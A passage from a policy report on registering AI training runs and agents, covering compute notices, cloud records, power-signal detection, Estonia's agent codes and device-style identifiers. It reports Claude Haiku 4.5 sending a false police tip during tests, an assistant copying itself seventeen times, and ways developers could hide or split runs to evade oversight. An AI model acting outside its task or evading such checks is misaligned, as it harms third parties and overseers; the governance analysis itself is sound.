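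The early notice may be hard to enforce. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the guidelines, companies that train a model intending to sell it in the EU should give early notice. But the guidelines are not binding, and a developer could argue in court that Article 2 exempts it until it releases the model.

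New York's law covers companies whose models stay internal, which the EU's rules mostly do not, but a company's statement has no field for the training run. A law that combined New York's trigger with the EU's early notice would provide the warning and also cover internal models.

### Checking notices against cloud and chip records

So far all of this information comes from the developer. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, say that enforcement of compute thresholds relies on self-reporting because there is no technical way to verify training. They think zero-knowledge proofs could provide one. These mathematical proofs let a company show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

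An easier check is to ask for both compute estimates, one from the model's design and one from the hardware. The two usually agree to within a factor of two. *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, but this seems too generous, since the EU's and New York's thresholds themselves differ by a factor of ten. A threefold gap should be enough for an official to ask questions. A developer that falsifies both estimates consistently will still pass.

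Cloud companies can provide independent evidence when a developer rents its chips. They already record how many chips each customer has, of what type and for how long, for billing and maintenance. Suppose one reports that a customer rented 10,000 H100s for 150 days. In that time, the chips could perform 1.3×10²⁶ FLOP at peak speed, or about 5×10²⁵ at 40% of peak. A declared run of 4.8×10²⁵ FLOP fits this record. If the customer has declared nothing, the authority can ask what the chips were used for, though the customer may have been running existing models for users rather than training a new one.

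For this to work, the cloud company has to know who its customer is. Know-your-customer rules, modelled on those for banks, would require it to check the identity of anyone renting a large amount of compute, who ultimately owns any company doing the renting, and what the customer wants the chips for.

Chip records help an authority find the clusters where large training runs are possible. Chip makers could report large sales, and owners could report large clusters. The records must also show who uses each cluster, because a register of owners alone would often lead an inspector to the company renting out the chips instead of the developer using them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains its estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, separates the compute each developer uses from what it owns, because some mainly rent.

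Jurisdiction is a serious obstacle for Europe. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and *Training Compute Thresholds* finds it unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand data from cloud companies or require them to check their customers. Developers could partly solve this by voluntarily asking their cloud companies to confirm the figures in a notice.

### Compute ledgers

Cloud records show how much compute a developer had, but usually not how the developer used it. Two proposals from November 2026 would have developers account for all their compute. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls for developers to report regularly how much compute goes to AI research, safety work and customers, and for outside auditors to verify the reports. The purpose is to let companies prove that they are slowing down, so that others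 can slow down too.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how such a ledger would work. A company logs every workload with its GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), the person or account behind it, the type of chip and the time. Entries for research also include the code and datasets. Staff and AI classifiers sort the workloads by whether they make models more capable. The company also converts different chips to a common unit and estimates how much of its hardware is idle. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as unrelated to capabilities. A third party audits the result.

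The published totals would not identify individual runs, but the database behind them could. The run in the worked example should appear there as about 33 million GPU-hours, and an auditor could compare that figure with the developer's notice and the cloud company's bill. The notice would then not require a separate measurement.

Dean and Larsen say their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. In the blog version (Larsen and Dean, 2026), they add that they published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

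An error of 6% may be tolerable for judging whether a company has cut its research by half, but it is large for a register of training runs. Suppose a company has the equivalent of a million H100s and 6% of its compute goes unrecorded. Those 60,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about five days and 10²⁶ in 48 days, so a frontier run could fit within that error. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* similarly argues that verifying only totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and use, is not enough to guard against covert development.

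### Runs that are hard to catch

If a developer splits the example run equally among five cloud companies, each handles 9.6×10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The developer still has to notify, because the law counts the whole model's compute, but a cloud company that reports only jobs above 10²⁵ FLOP would report nothing. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) concludes that authorities could probably detect such splitting if cloud companies identified their customers and pooled their reports. The reporting threshold for cloud companies should also be well below the one for developers.

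When many independent participants train a model together, it is unclear who should register the run. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that about 20 participants trained together, each with eight B200 chips. Anyone could join, and software from Covenant AI coordinated the work over a blockchain. The model was about as good as models from 2023 or 2024. Even at a generous 10¹⁵ effective FLOP per second per chip, 160 chips would need two years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so this method is not yet a way around the threshold. In case it becomes one, a law could require registration by whoever coordinates the run or, if nobody coordinates it, by whoever publishes the weights.

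Handling repeated small updates is mainly a matter of keeping a running total of compute in each registry entry, because no single update looks important enough to report. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its model after pretraining starts as part of the same model, so the compute adds up. A model that starts at 8×10²⁴ FLOP and gets an update of 3×10²³ FLOP every month passes the EU's threshold with the seventh update. *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests that developers that train continuously give notice when they commit to a training programme that they expect to pass the threshold within a set period.

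When a developer owns its data centres, there is no independent cloud company to ask about its training runs. Power readings might supply some of the missing evidence. In most large runs, the chips calculate, exchange results and start again in step, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm as its pace drifts. On simulated data, the program detected at least 96% of training runs in data centres whose operators claimed only to be serving users, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, as long as the operators did nothing else to hide the training.

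Of eight methods tested for hiding a training run, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detection program still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model this way also took 93–267% more compute.

These are good results for such a cheap device, but they come from simulations, and the method depends on chips working in step. It is most useful at a site where nobody should be training. At a lab's main research site, some training is always under way, so detecting it does not show whether the lab has left a run out of its notices.

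Efficient runs below the threshold are the hardest case because developers don't have to report them, so there is no false entry to find. *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. But if outsiders overestimated Anthropic's compute as much as the company says, this test could have cast suspicion on an honest developer that trained its models efficiently. Unusually good performance can give an official a reason to ask for the ledger, but it is poor evidence of a false report.

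A lower threshold for notices would catch more of these runs but create more paperwork. The 10,000 chips in the example perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, so many of a large lab's routine experiments might exceed that amount. To limit the paperwork, a registry could require a quarterly list of all runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with advance notice only for those the developer expects to exceed 10²⁵.

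## Registering deployed agents

Even with a low compute threshold, a register of models or training runs would hold only hundreds or perhaps thousands of entries. Agents are much harder to list. Anyone can start one in seconds, and it may finish its work and disappear before its operator could register it. Running the same program again creates a copy, which may share the original's name, settings and passwords. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, warns that there could soon be billions of agents and that information about their deployment is poorly developed.

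One model can also run agents for thousands of unrelated people and companies. A register of models would show who built the model behind a fraudulent invoice, but not who sent it.

### One product counted three ways

Suppose a company sells a single agent product to 100,000 operators, and each operator runs 20 instances a day. Registering the product would require one entry, registering each operator would require 100,000, and registering each instance would add 2 million new entries a day, or 730 million a year.

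| Unit | Entries | What an official can find out | What the official still has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 | Who makes the agent, which model it uses, whom to call about a fault that affects all customers | On whose behalf a particular agent acted |
| Operator | 100,000 | Who answers for an agent and how to reach them | Which of the operator's instances acted, and on what instructions |
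| Instance | 2 million a day | Which copy acted, when it started and stopped, what started it | What the copy did in detail, unless somebody kept a log |

The 2 million daily records would be easy to store, since at one kilobyte each they would take up only two gigabytes. But if the average instance runs for ten minutes, only about 14,000 are running at any moment (2 million × 10 ÷ 1,440 minutes in a day), and with a daily filing deadline, nearly every record would reach the authority after the agent had stopped. Only software could file at this rate, and if it got one record in a thousand wrong, it would add 2,000 false records a day for this product alone.

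A product entry is cheap and works well for recalls. If researchers discover that strangers can trick the agent into revealing its users' passwords, the regulator needs to contact only one company. A product entry is much less useful to a tenant who receives a forged eviction notice from a landlord's AI agent, because it identifies only a software company with 100,000 customers, which may refuse to say which customer was responsible, whereas an operator entry would identify the landlord.

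Existing law can often cover the rest. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

Officials need instance records when an operator denies that its agent did something, or when they have to stop one copy without interrupting others that are doing useful work. The records also show which agent started which. In the slow-internet example from Arbel and colleagues, an assistant made seventeen copies of itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* counts any copy that another agent creates as an agent, along with any group of agents that act together. By that definition, the household has at least nineteen agents, counting the assistant, its seventeen copies and the group. The exact count makes little difference to the FBI if every entry leads to the same person.

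Telephone companies deal with a similar problem by keeping a list of subscribers and a separate log of calls, which the police can request. Similarly, an official register could list agent products and their operators, while the company that hosts the agents logs the instances. Each instance would carry a number that links it to both records. The law would need to set how long the host must keep the log, because people may not notice harm caused by an agent for months.

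### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites during the company's tests and internal work.

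A web form typically gives the recipient some text and the internet address of a computer. An officer can't easily tell from these whether a witness or an AI model wrote the tip, and the address may belong to a cloud company with millions of customers. If the tip had carried an agent identifier, the police could have learned that an AI system sent it, that Anthropic was running the system, and whom to call. With an instance number, Anthropic could have gone straight to the log of that session.

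A product entry for Claude Haiku 4.5 would have been enough here only because Anthropic was both the developer and the operator. If a customer's agent had sent the tip, the police would have needed the operator entry. A register limited to agents on sale could also have missed this agent, because Anthropic was using it internally.

The identifier would have helped only if a person or program had read it. An officer clearing out spam might have ignored it, but a website that automatically checked for agent identifiers could have set the tip aside and notified Anthropic the same day.

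### Estonia's agent code

Estonia is trying to register agents at the operator level. The Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) announced in June that Prime Minister Kristen Michal had backed a plan for "AI ID codes". Under the plan, AI could act for people, companies or organisations within defined limits, and others could verify and audit what it did.

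*Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) explains that Estonia aims to extend to AI agents a system that Estonians already use to act for one another. Bloomberg's headline said that Estonia would grant AI bots legal rights, and Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, thinks that nearly all of the coverage misunderstood the plan.

Every resident of Estonia has an eleven-digit personal code, which state registers, banks and pharmacies all use. The code is not secret, so to log in or sign something, a person also needs an ID card or a phone-based equivalent, with a PIN. An accountant can file a company's taxes under her own code because the company has given her a mandate, which records who grants the authority, who receives it, what it covers and when it ends. For tax and customs reporting alone, Ilves counted at least 191 separate permissions that he could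 grant.

Software has no identification code, so nobody can give it a mandate to act for them. When someone has an agent do an accountant's job through their own login, the tax office sees only that person.

In the design Ilves described in August, a person would get a second code in the same format, probably beginning with 9, in a separate register. The code would belong to the person, not to any particular agent. Ilves cites Taavi Kotka, who once held the same government post, as arguing that somebody might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a single day. That person could use one code for all of them and would not have to file again after switching products.

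Estonia's draft law that ministries reviewed in October was narrower than the June plan. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), summarising a report by the public broadcaster ERR, describes an "agent code" linked to a person in a shared register, where authorities could check whom an agent was acting for. The government had first planned to let individuals and companies register several agents each. It now intends to start with individuals only, with one agent each, and to assess how the system works before going further.

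"One agent each" could mean one agent or one code per person. The difference matters when someone has several agents, such as one for shopping, one for email and one for tax. If the code belongs to a single agent, the other two cannot be registered. If it belongs to the person, as Ilves proposed, all three can use it, but an official who looks it up will not learn which one acted.

The narrowing also excludes the operators most likely to run agents in large numbers. A company in Anthropic's position in the Philadelphia case could not have registered. Registration is also voluntary under the draft, so anyone who wants to keep an agent hidden can choose not to register it.

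Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and poorly prepared, warned that it could be dangerous in its current form, and recommended that ministries not approve it. Arne Ansper, a development manager there, told ERR that registration alone does not make an agent secure. He said the agent would also need a way to authenticate itself and sign that is as strong as the ID card or its phone-based equivalents. If the agent's security were weaker and its owner gave it broad authority, overall security could fall.

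A person signs by entering a PIN, but an agent that books flights overnight has to sign when nobody is there. Its key therefore has to be stored where software can reach it, and a thief who copied the key could use every power the owner had granted. An agent's code proves very little without a key. Estonian personal codes appear on invoices and class lists, and if agent codes were equally public, anyone could enter someone else's. Estonia's data protection regulator also questioned what a register entry could prove, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system*.

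The State Chancellery, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet and is not a ministry, was the only government body to approve the draft by the deadline.

The minister responsible for the draft, Liina Vahtras, replied that the codes would not give agents identities of their own but would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. A few weeks earlier, her article *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (Vahtras, 2026), which named her as head of Estonia's e-Residency programme, had called for a way to establish who authorised an agent and who answers for it. Her reply addresses the fear that Estonia is creating artificial citizens, but not Ansper's point. A bank can separate a customer from the customer's agent only if the agent uses the code every time and nobody else can use it.

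The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November 2026. The bill would amend the Public Information Act, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026), and Estonia's parliament still has to vote on it. *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), a report in Estonia's Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости, says that supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt. The report also gives a broader official aim than the minister's reply did, which is to guarantee that agents' actions are safe, under control and linked to a specific person. A register can provide that link, but safety and control depend mostly on what banks and public agencies allow an agent to do once it has shown its code.

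Other Estonian projects deal with how institutions limit and check agents. "Kratt Nation", a working group's paper, argues that the systems receiving an agent's actions should enforce its limits. If a tax portal refuses any refund claim above €500 from an agent, the limit holds even when the agent malfunctions. *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, a project of the state's information system authority (RIA), looks at how an institution can verify an agent's authority and record what it did. Without such checks, few people would have a practical reason to get a code.

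### Proposals from legal scholars and researchers

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session with Claude. They compare this to aircraft, where crash investigators need to know which Boeing 747 was involved as well as what is known about 747s in general. The company that deploys the system would issue the identifier and attach information to it, such as safety certifications and whom to contact to shut the system down. Companies would take part because the people and businesses dealing with their agents would want identifiers and might come to insist on them. An official register could still be small, since a company's software could issue 2 million identifiers a day and keep the records itself.

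In *Agents, Inc*, Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes a framework modelled on company law. Werbach argues that tort, contract and agency law cannot by themselves make agents accountable because some preconditions are missing. Courts need ways to identify who is responsible, trace what caused the harm and establish what authority the agent had. Where an agent handles money or poses significant risks, there must also be funds to settle disputes.

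Werbach would register agents in tiers, which seems sensible because some agents may need more financial backing than others. A name and a contact may be enough for an agent that sorts a calendar, whereas one that trades shares could need insurance as well. Operators might have more reason to register if they got limited liability in return, as founders who register a company usually do. But offering this would be risky unless operators also had to carry insurance, because somebody could otherwise put a dangerous agent in a shell company with no money and leave its victims without compensation.

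Hadfield treats registering autonomous agents as a separate regime from registering frontier models. Under her definition, people would have to register an agent before it could lawfully do business, and the entry would have to lead to whoever is responsible for the agent. In their 2026 article, Hadfield and colleagues add "model deployment cards", which would report how agents behave after release. These would work well at the product level, where one card could summarise millions of instances.

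*Law at the Speed of AI*, a paper from November 2026, proposes the most demanding scheme. It would tie each AI system to an identified person or company and give the system a machine-readable legal document setting out what it may do. Software would check the system's actions against that document as they happened. Withdrawing the document would end the agent's authority, which the paper calls a legal kill switch. The incentive to register is that organisations would admit only registered agents.

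A registry entry that names only the operator would show who is responsible for an agent at far lower cost than the full scheme, which needs every important counterparty to run compatible checks. The paper also lists empirical validation among its open questions.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which ties an AI's action to a human, from "thick" identification, which separates one AI from another as a lasting entity. To provide both, they propose an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that is owned by humans, run by AIs, and able to hold property and be sued. Anyone who puts assets into such a corporation has a reason to control which agents can spend them. A court wouldn't have to decide whether several copies of an AI are one agent, because it could collect from the corporation they were working for.

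All of these schemes are meant to lead an investigator to a person or company that a court can reach. Thin identification, which an operator register provides, is usually enough for this. Thick identification would become necessary if the law gave agents property or duties of their own, which Estonia has said it is not doing.

### What researchers can catalogue without a legal duty

Outside researchers have built a catalogue of agent products, though they cannot require companies to file information. Staufer and colleagues (2026) compiled the latest edition, the 2025 AI Agent Index. *Governance & Regulation*, an online survey of research on agents, reports that the index covers 30 state-of-the-art systems. The researchers selected agents that act with considerable autonomy, have a large public or commercial presence, and are open enough for outsiders to study. They tried to fill in 45 fields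 for each agent, using public documents and correspondence with developers.

The researchers found no public information for about 200 of the resulting 1,350 fields. They could fill roughly 85%, a good result for a small team without legal powers. But the missing information is often what a regulator would most want, because most developers disclosed little about safety, evaluations and effects on society. An earlier edition found the same pattern. According to AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents*, most developers released code and documentation, but fewer than 20% disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations.

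The 85% measures how complete the records are, not what share of agents the index covers. The researchers chose prominent agents, so the index can't be used to estimate how many others exist. The index also doesn't list operators. Developers normally keep their customer lists confidential, so a researcher would have no public source for the 100,000 names in the example.

AI Frontiers suggests that governance institutions could keep their own agent index. A government could start a product register with these 30 entries and require developers to supply the missing information. It would then have a useful list within weeks, while it worked out how to register operators.

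### All agents or only some

The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argues that Europe must build a digital identity infrastructure that makes agents identifiable and verifiable. It warns that without one, impersonation and unverifiable automation could become impossible to distinguish from legitimate actions. This is an argument for registering every agent, since people can't trust that an unlabelled message comes from a human if many agents have no label. A universal rule also avoids arguments about which tasks are risky, and it covers agents that change tasks, such as an assistant that summarises the news and later buys plane tickets.

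The alternative is to require registration only for agents that can make payments, enter contracts or reach sensitive systems such as medical records. Suppose 30,000 of the 100,000 operators give their agents any of these powers, and one instance in twenty uses them. The register would need 30,000 operator entries instead of 100,000, and investigators would need to be able to trace 100,000 instances a day instead of 2 million. The other 70,000 operators, whose agents only read and summarise, would not have to register.

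The duty to register should begin when the operator gives the agent the power to spend money, for instance by giving it a card number. If the duty began with the first payment, an agent that runs for only ten minutes could pay and disappear before anyone had registered it. Registering the power also makes the entry last longer, because an operator who replaces the agent every week but keeps the same spending limit would not have to file again.

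The Philadelphia tip shows a weakness in the limited approach. Claude needed only a public web form to send it, and did not have to pay, sign anything or get into a restricted system. A designer could add "contacting people" to the list of powers, and Chan and colleagues name contact with real humans as a case where identifiers are especially worthwhile. But that addition would bring in nearly every agent that sends email, making the register close to universal again. Adding submissions to the police, courts and emergency services instead would cover the Philadelphia case while bringing in far fewer agents.

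Privacy is another reason to keep the scope narrow. A list of people who operate agents reveals little, but records of instances could show that somebody's agent contacted a cancer clinic and a divorce lawyer in the same week. If the agent shows the same code everywhere, the services it visits could also combine their records without the state's help. Estonians are used to having one number for everything, but people in many other countries would probably object. Keeping instance logs with the hosting companies would help, as would letting an agent show each service a different code that only the registry could match to a person, on a court order.

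Even companies that want to register their agents accurately will struggle to, because they may not know about all of them. *Law at the Speed of AI* says that agents are in use without approval inside most organisations, often without the directors' knowledge. *AI agents must be as accountable as human workers*, an opinion piece from Singapore Law Watch, describes a registry as Singapore's latest step on agents. It recommends that organisations know which agents exist, give each a named human owner, and be able to withdraw any agent's access immediately. An official register would depend on companies' own records of their agents.

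Self-hosted agents are even harder to register. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are publicly available, and run an agent on a home computer. No hosting company issues an identifier or keeps a log, and the operator may be the only person who knows the agent exists. A universal duty to register such agents would be almost impossible to enforce, because the authority would have no other records to check its register against.

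A limited duty has a better chance of working, because an agent must go through a bank to make a payment and a hospital to open a medical record. Either can ask for a code, whoever built the agent. The owner can get around this by giving the agent their own login, so that the bank cannot tell it from the customer. But the bank still knows whose account was used, and the law can hold that customer responsible for what happens under the login. Not knowing that a machine acted makes malfunctions harder to spot, but it matters less for deciding who pays.

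On websites without a login, an agent that leaves out its registration code looks like any other visitor. A police force could demand identification from everyone who submits a tip, but it would lose witnesses who want to stay anonymous. Registration would therefore do little against a person who deliberately floods the force's tip form with lies. It would have helped with the Philadelphia tip, though, because a known company was running the agent and could have labelled it.

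An agent with no operator has nobody to register it. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that unregistered agents able to copy themselves could contribute to broad economic instability, and cites Anthropic research from October 2026 on whether models can replicate without a data centre. Requiring banks and cloud companies to refuse unregistered agents might still restrict an agent with no operator, because it would have more trouble paying for computers to run on. The rule would restrict an agent running on stolen machines much less.

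## Identifiers that last when models and agents change

A registry entry helps only if people can still find it after the model or agent it describes has changed. Suppose a hospital discovers in 2028 that an AI model gave it dangerous advice on drug doses a year earlier. By then the developer may have updated the model dozens of times, renamed it and sold it to another company. An official can find the right record only if the hospital stored an identifier at the time and the identifier still works.

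An identifier must refer to only one thing and lead to a record about it. It must still lead there after the thing's name, owner or web address changes, which is called identifier persistence. Nobody may reassign it to something else, because old invoices, logs and court files will still contain it.

It is easy to confuse an identifier with the things around it, which change at different times:

| | What it does | Example for an agent | When it changes |
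|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Tells people what to call the agent | "Tessa" | Whenever the owner likes |
| Identifier | Refers to the agent permanently | A random code | Never |
| Credential | Proves who controls the identifier | A secret key on a chip | When the key expires, gets lost or passes to a new owner |
| Record | Holds the facts | Owner, contact, dates | Whenever the facts change, with the old values kept |

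Using a name or number for the wrong purpose causes trouble. In *Agent Identity Registry System*, a proposal for numbering AI agents, Drake (2026) rejects internet domains as permanent identifiers because owners only lease them. A domain can expire and pass to a stranger, who would then inherit the previous owner's history. American banks made a different mistake when they accepted Social Security numbers as proof of identity, as they often did, because anyone who learned a customer's number could pose as that customer.

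### A number in two parts

Medical devices are the best precedent for AI identifiers, because regulators had to number products that manufacturers keep revising. Under a US rule from 2013, most devices carry a unique device identifier (UDI). It has two parts, according to *UDI Basics*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration. The device identifier gives the company that labelled the device and the exact version or model. The production identifier gives any details of the individual item that are on the label, such as its serial number, batch or expiry date.

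If a pacemaker model has a badly designed battery, a hospital needs the device identifier to find every patient who has that model. If only one batch was contaminated, the production identifier lets the hospital contact only the patients whose pacemakers came from that batch.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) specifies that a "unique" identifier need not be different for every item. It requires a serial number for powered implants such as pacemakers but allows a batch number for other implants. A register of agents could make a similar distinction, giving a number to each instance of an agent that moves money and a single product number to an agent that summarises the news.

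The EU also groups related versions under a code above the device identifier. For software, this code links products with the same intended purpose, risk class and essential design, much like the family entries that McKernon and colleagues proposed for models.

Under the US federal regulation *Unique Device Identification* (eCFR, 2013), a device identifier may refer to only one version or model. A manufacturer that discontinues a device may not give its identifier to another, but may use it again if it brings back the same device unchanged. A company that relabels someone else's device must assign a new identifier and keep a record linking it to the old one. When a new identifier replaces an old one for the same version, the manufacturer reports both to the FDA's database.

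### When a device needs a new number

The EU requires a new device identifier after any change that could lead people to misidentify a device or lose track of it. The listed examples include changes to the device's name or version, the number of items in a package, whether it comes sterile, and critical warnings such as the presence of latex.

Under the rule for software, a manufacturer needs a new device identifier if a modification changes the software's original performance, its safety or intended use, or how it interprets data. Bug fixes, security patches and efficiency improvements need only a new production identifier. For example, if a program measures tumours on scans, a faster release that gives the same measurements would keep its device identifier, but a retrained release that draws the edges of tumours differently would need a new one.

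This rule is a good starting point for AI models because it depends on how the software behaves, whereas a compute threshold depends on how much work the change took. But the EU counts "new or modified algorithms" as a significant change, and nearly every round of further training alters a model's performance a little. If developers took the rule literally, they might need a new model number every few weeks, and hospitals would struggle to see that two numbers referred to nearly identical models. An AI register therefore needs to state how much a model can change before it needs a new number, for example by setting a margin on tests of dangerous capabilities.

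It also has to settle who applies the margin. Under the US regulation, the labeller sets the limits that define a version, so two manufacturers could number the same change differently. New York's rule on modified models has the same weakness. The Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of EU countries' representatives, narrows this discretion in its guidance *UDI Assignment to Medical Device Software* (2018), which lists changes that always need a new number, including a new version number or a new language for the user interface. But the guidance is not binding, and manufacturers still evaluate their own changes.

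An AI register should keep a system's identifier when its name changes and list the old name in the record. A chatbot's name can change overnight for marketing reasons, and a new identifier would separate its record from earlier complaints. The EU requires a new identifier when a medical device's trade name changes, which makes sense for a nurse who reads both from a box but would be a poor fit for AI.

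### Getting the number into records people use

FDA's *Benefits of a UDI System* says the US system is fully implemented but that its benefits depend on hospitals, insurers and others using the identifiers. Manufacturers had to print them from the start, but hospitals did not have to record them.

Health-record software has been able to store UDIs for years. To get federal certification, it must record the UDIs of a patient's implants and separate out details such as the batch and serial number, according to the government's guide, *Implantable device list* (2024). But hospitals with this software can still leave the UDI field empty. *Preliminary feasibility assessment of CDM-based active surveillance*, a Korean study of device data in hospital records, says UDIs have had limited effect because neither health records nor insurance claims contain them.

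The US government has now given hospitals a reason to fill in the field. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) summarises a rule from the agency that runs Medicare. The rule adds a measure on implant UDIs to the agency's programme for electronic records from 2027, more than 13 years after the labelling rule. According to the FDA, the version proposed in April would have each hospital answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it captured the complete UDI for each implant. A hospital would have to answer "No" whether it missed one implant in a thousand or recorded none, so the answers cannot show what share of implants is traceable.

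Insurance claims are further behind. A newer version of the US electronic claims format has room for the device identifier, but a federal advisory committee recommended against adopting that version. The FDA wrote to the committee about the recommendation in July 2023.

*Research on the construction of a digital medical consumables asset management system* reports a study in South Korea by Choi and colleagues, who found registered unique device identifiers (UDIs) for only 32.62% of 42,171 claim codes. Each code corresponded to 53 UDIs on average. If a manufacturer recalls one of those 53 devices, the claims can show that a patient received a device in the group, but someone has to check the hospital file to find out which one. A company that logs only "Claude" or "GPT" would have the same problem after a fault in one version.

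Manufacturers could voluntarily enter devices in the EU's own database, EUDAMED, from October 2021, but the European Commission made registration mandatory only from 28 May 2026, nine years after the regulation. Companies now also need a registration number of their own, according to *EUDAMED reaches a major milestone*, from the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe. For devices already on sale, BSI, a British certification body, gives the deadline as 27 November, while *Mandatory use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices*, from Ireland's regulator, HPRA, gives it as 28 November. The deadline is too recent to judge how complete the database is.

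AI developers can avoid much of this delay because their customers' computers already exchange data with theirs. The European Union requires medical software to show its UDI on a start-up or "about" screen, and software without a user interface must be able to send the UDI to other programs. An AI service could likewise return the model's full identifier with every answer, and a hospital's software would then store it automatically.

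### Copied phone numbers

A printed number can end up on the wrong thing. *Unique Device Identification–Based Linkage of Hierarchically Accessible Data Domains*, a paper on surgical data, notes that a unique device identifier (UDI) cannot identify an implant beyond doubt once it is in the body, so the hospital has to trust its paperwork. Most people in a hospital have no reason to swap labels, but thieves have a reason to swap the identifiers on stolen phones.

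Every mobile phone should have its own 15-digit International Mobile Equipment Identity, or IMEI, which it sends to the network. In the number 490154203237518:

- 49015420 is the code for the model;
- 323751 identifies the unit;
- 8 is the check digit.

Six digits allow a million units for each model code, so a popular phone needs several codes. To get the check digit, a computer doubles every second digit of the first 14, then adds up all the digits (an 18 counts as 1 + 8). Here the total is 52, so the check digit is 8, which brings the total to the next multiple of ten. If a clerk mistypes one digit, the total no longer ends in zero and the computer rejects the number.

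The check digit can't detect copying, because a copied number passes the test too. In 2020, police in the Indian city of Meerut reported that more than 13,000 Vivo phones were using the same IMEI. In Britain, a spokesman for the network BT Cellnet told the BBC in the early 2000s that a tenth of IMEIs were not unique. Parliament made it a crime in 2002 to change a phone's IMEI without the manufacturer's permission, because thieves were changing IMEIs to get around the networks' lists of stolen phones.

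A network operator may notice the same IMEI in two distant cities at once but can't tell from the number which phone is the original.

The SIM card in the same phone solves this problem. It contains a secret key that it never sends to the network. The network sends a random challenge, the card uses the key to calculate a reply, and the network checks the reply using its own copy of the key. Someone who overhears the exchange can't reuse it, because the next challenge will be different. Agents can do the same with a digital signature, which lets a bank check the reply with a public key without knowing the secret one. Estonia's agent codes would need a check of this kind.

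A credential proves less for a model than for an agent. A cloud company can sign a statement that build 2 of a model wrote an answer when it actually ran a cheaper one. The signature shows that the company made the statement, but someone still has to discover that it is false.

### Who keeps the link working

A digital object identifier (DOI) is a permanent code for a document, usually a scholarly article. A central website redirects readers who enter the code to the article's current address. When a journal moves, its publisher has to update the address, and if the publisher closes, someone else has to keep a copy of the article and redirect the code to it.

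In a 2024 study, Martin Eve searched the main digital archives for more than 7 million articles with DOIs and found no copy of about 28% of them. Most of the links to those missing articles probably still worked at the time, but they depended on the publisher staying in business. This suggests that permanent codes for AI models will also fail in large numbers unless the law names somebody to take over the records of a developer that closes.

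US medical device regulation provides for the possibility that an agency issuing device identifiers will stop doing so. The FDA accredits private agencies to run the numbering systems, first for three years and then for seven at a time. An agency that does not plan to renew must tell the FDA at least nine months ahead and explain how companies can go on using the numbers it issued. If no accredited agency remains, the FDA issues numbers itself.

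Records must also remain available after the product is withdrawn. Data archives commonly replace a withdrawn dataset with a "tombstone" page that describes what was there and explains why it was removed. The EU's device database has to keep data on devices that are no longer sold, since a patient may carry an implant for 15 years after its manufacturer stops making it. But manufacturers no longer have to check those entries, so the phone number in an old one may be out of date.

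After a developer withdraws an open-weight model, everybody who downloaded it can keep running it. The register should therefore mark the model as withdrawn and give the date and reason, and the developer should have to keep the contact details current. The law could end that duty after a fixed period, such as ten years, and then make the registry responsible for the entry.

### One model through five changes

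Suppose a developer releases a 70-billion-parameter model called Heron, offering it online and licensing the weights to some customers. The register gives each model a random code and each exact configuration a build number, like the two parts of a UDI.

| Event | Number afterwards | Effect on the identifier |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases Heron | KQ7M2, build 1 | New |
| The developer silently updates it | KQ7M2, build 2 | Extended |
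| An insurer fine-tunes it | R3XPD, build 1 (parent: KQ7M2, build 2) | Changed |
| The insurer quantises its version | R3XPD, build 2 | Extended |
| The insurer sells its version to another firm | R3XPD, build 2 | Kept |

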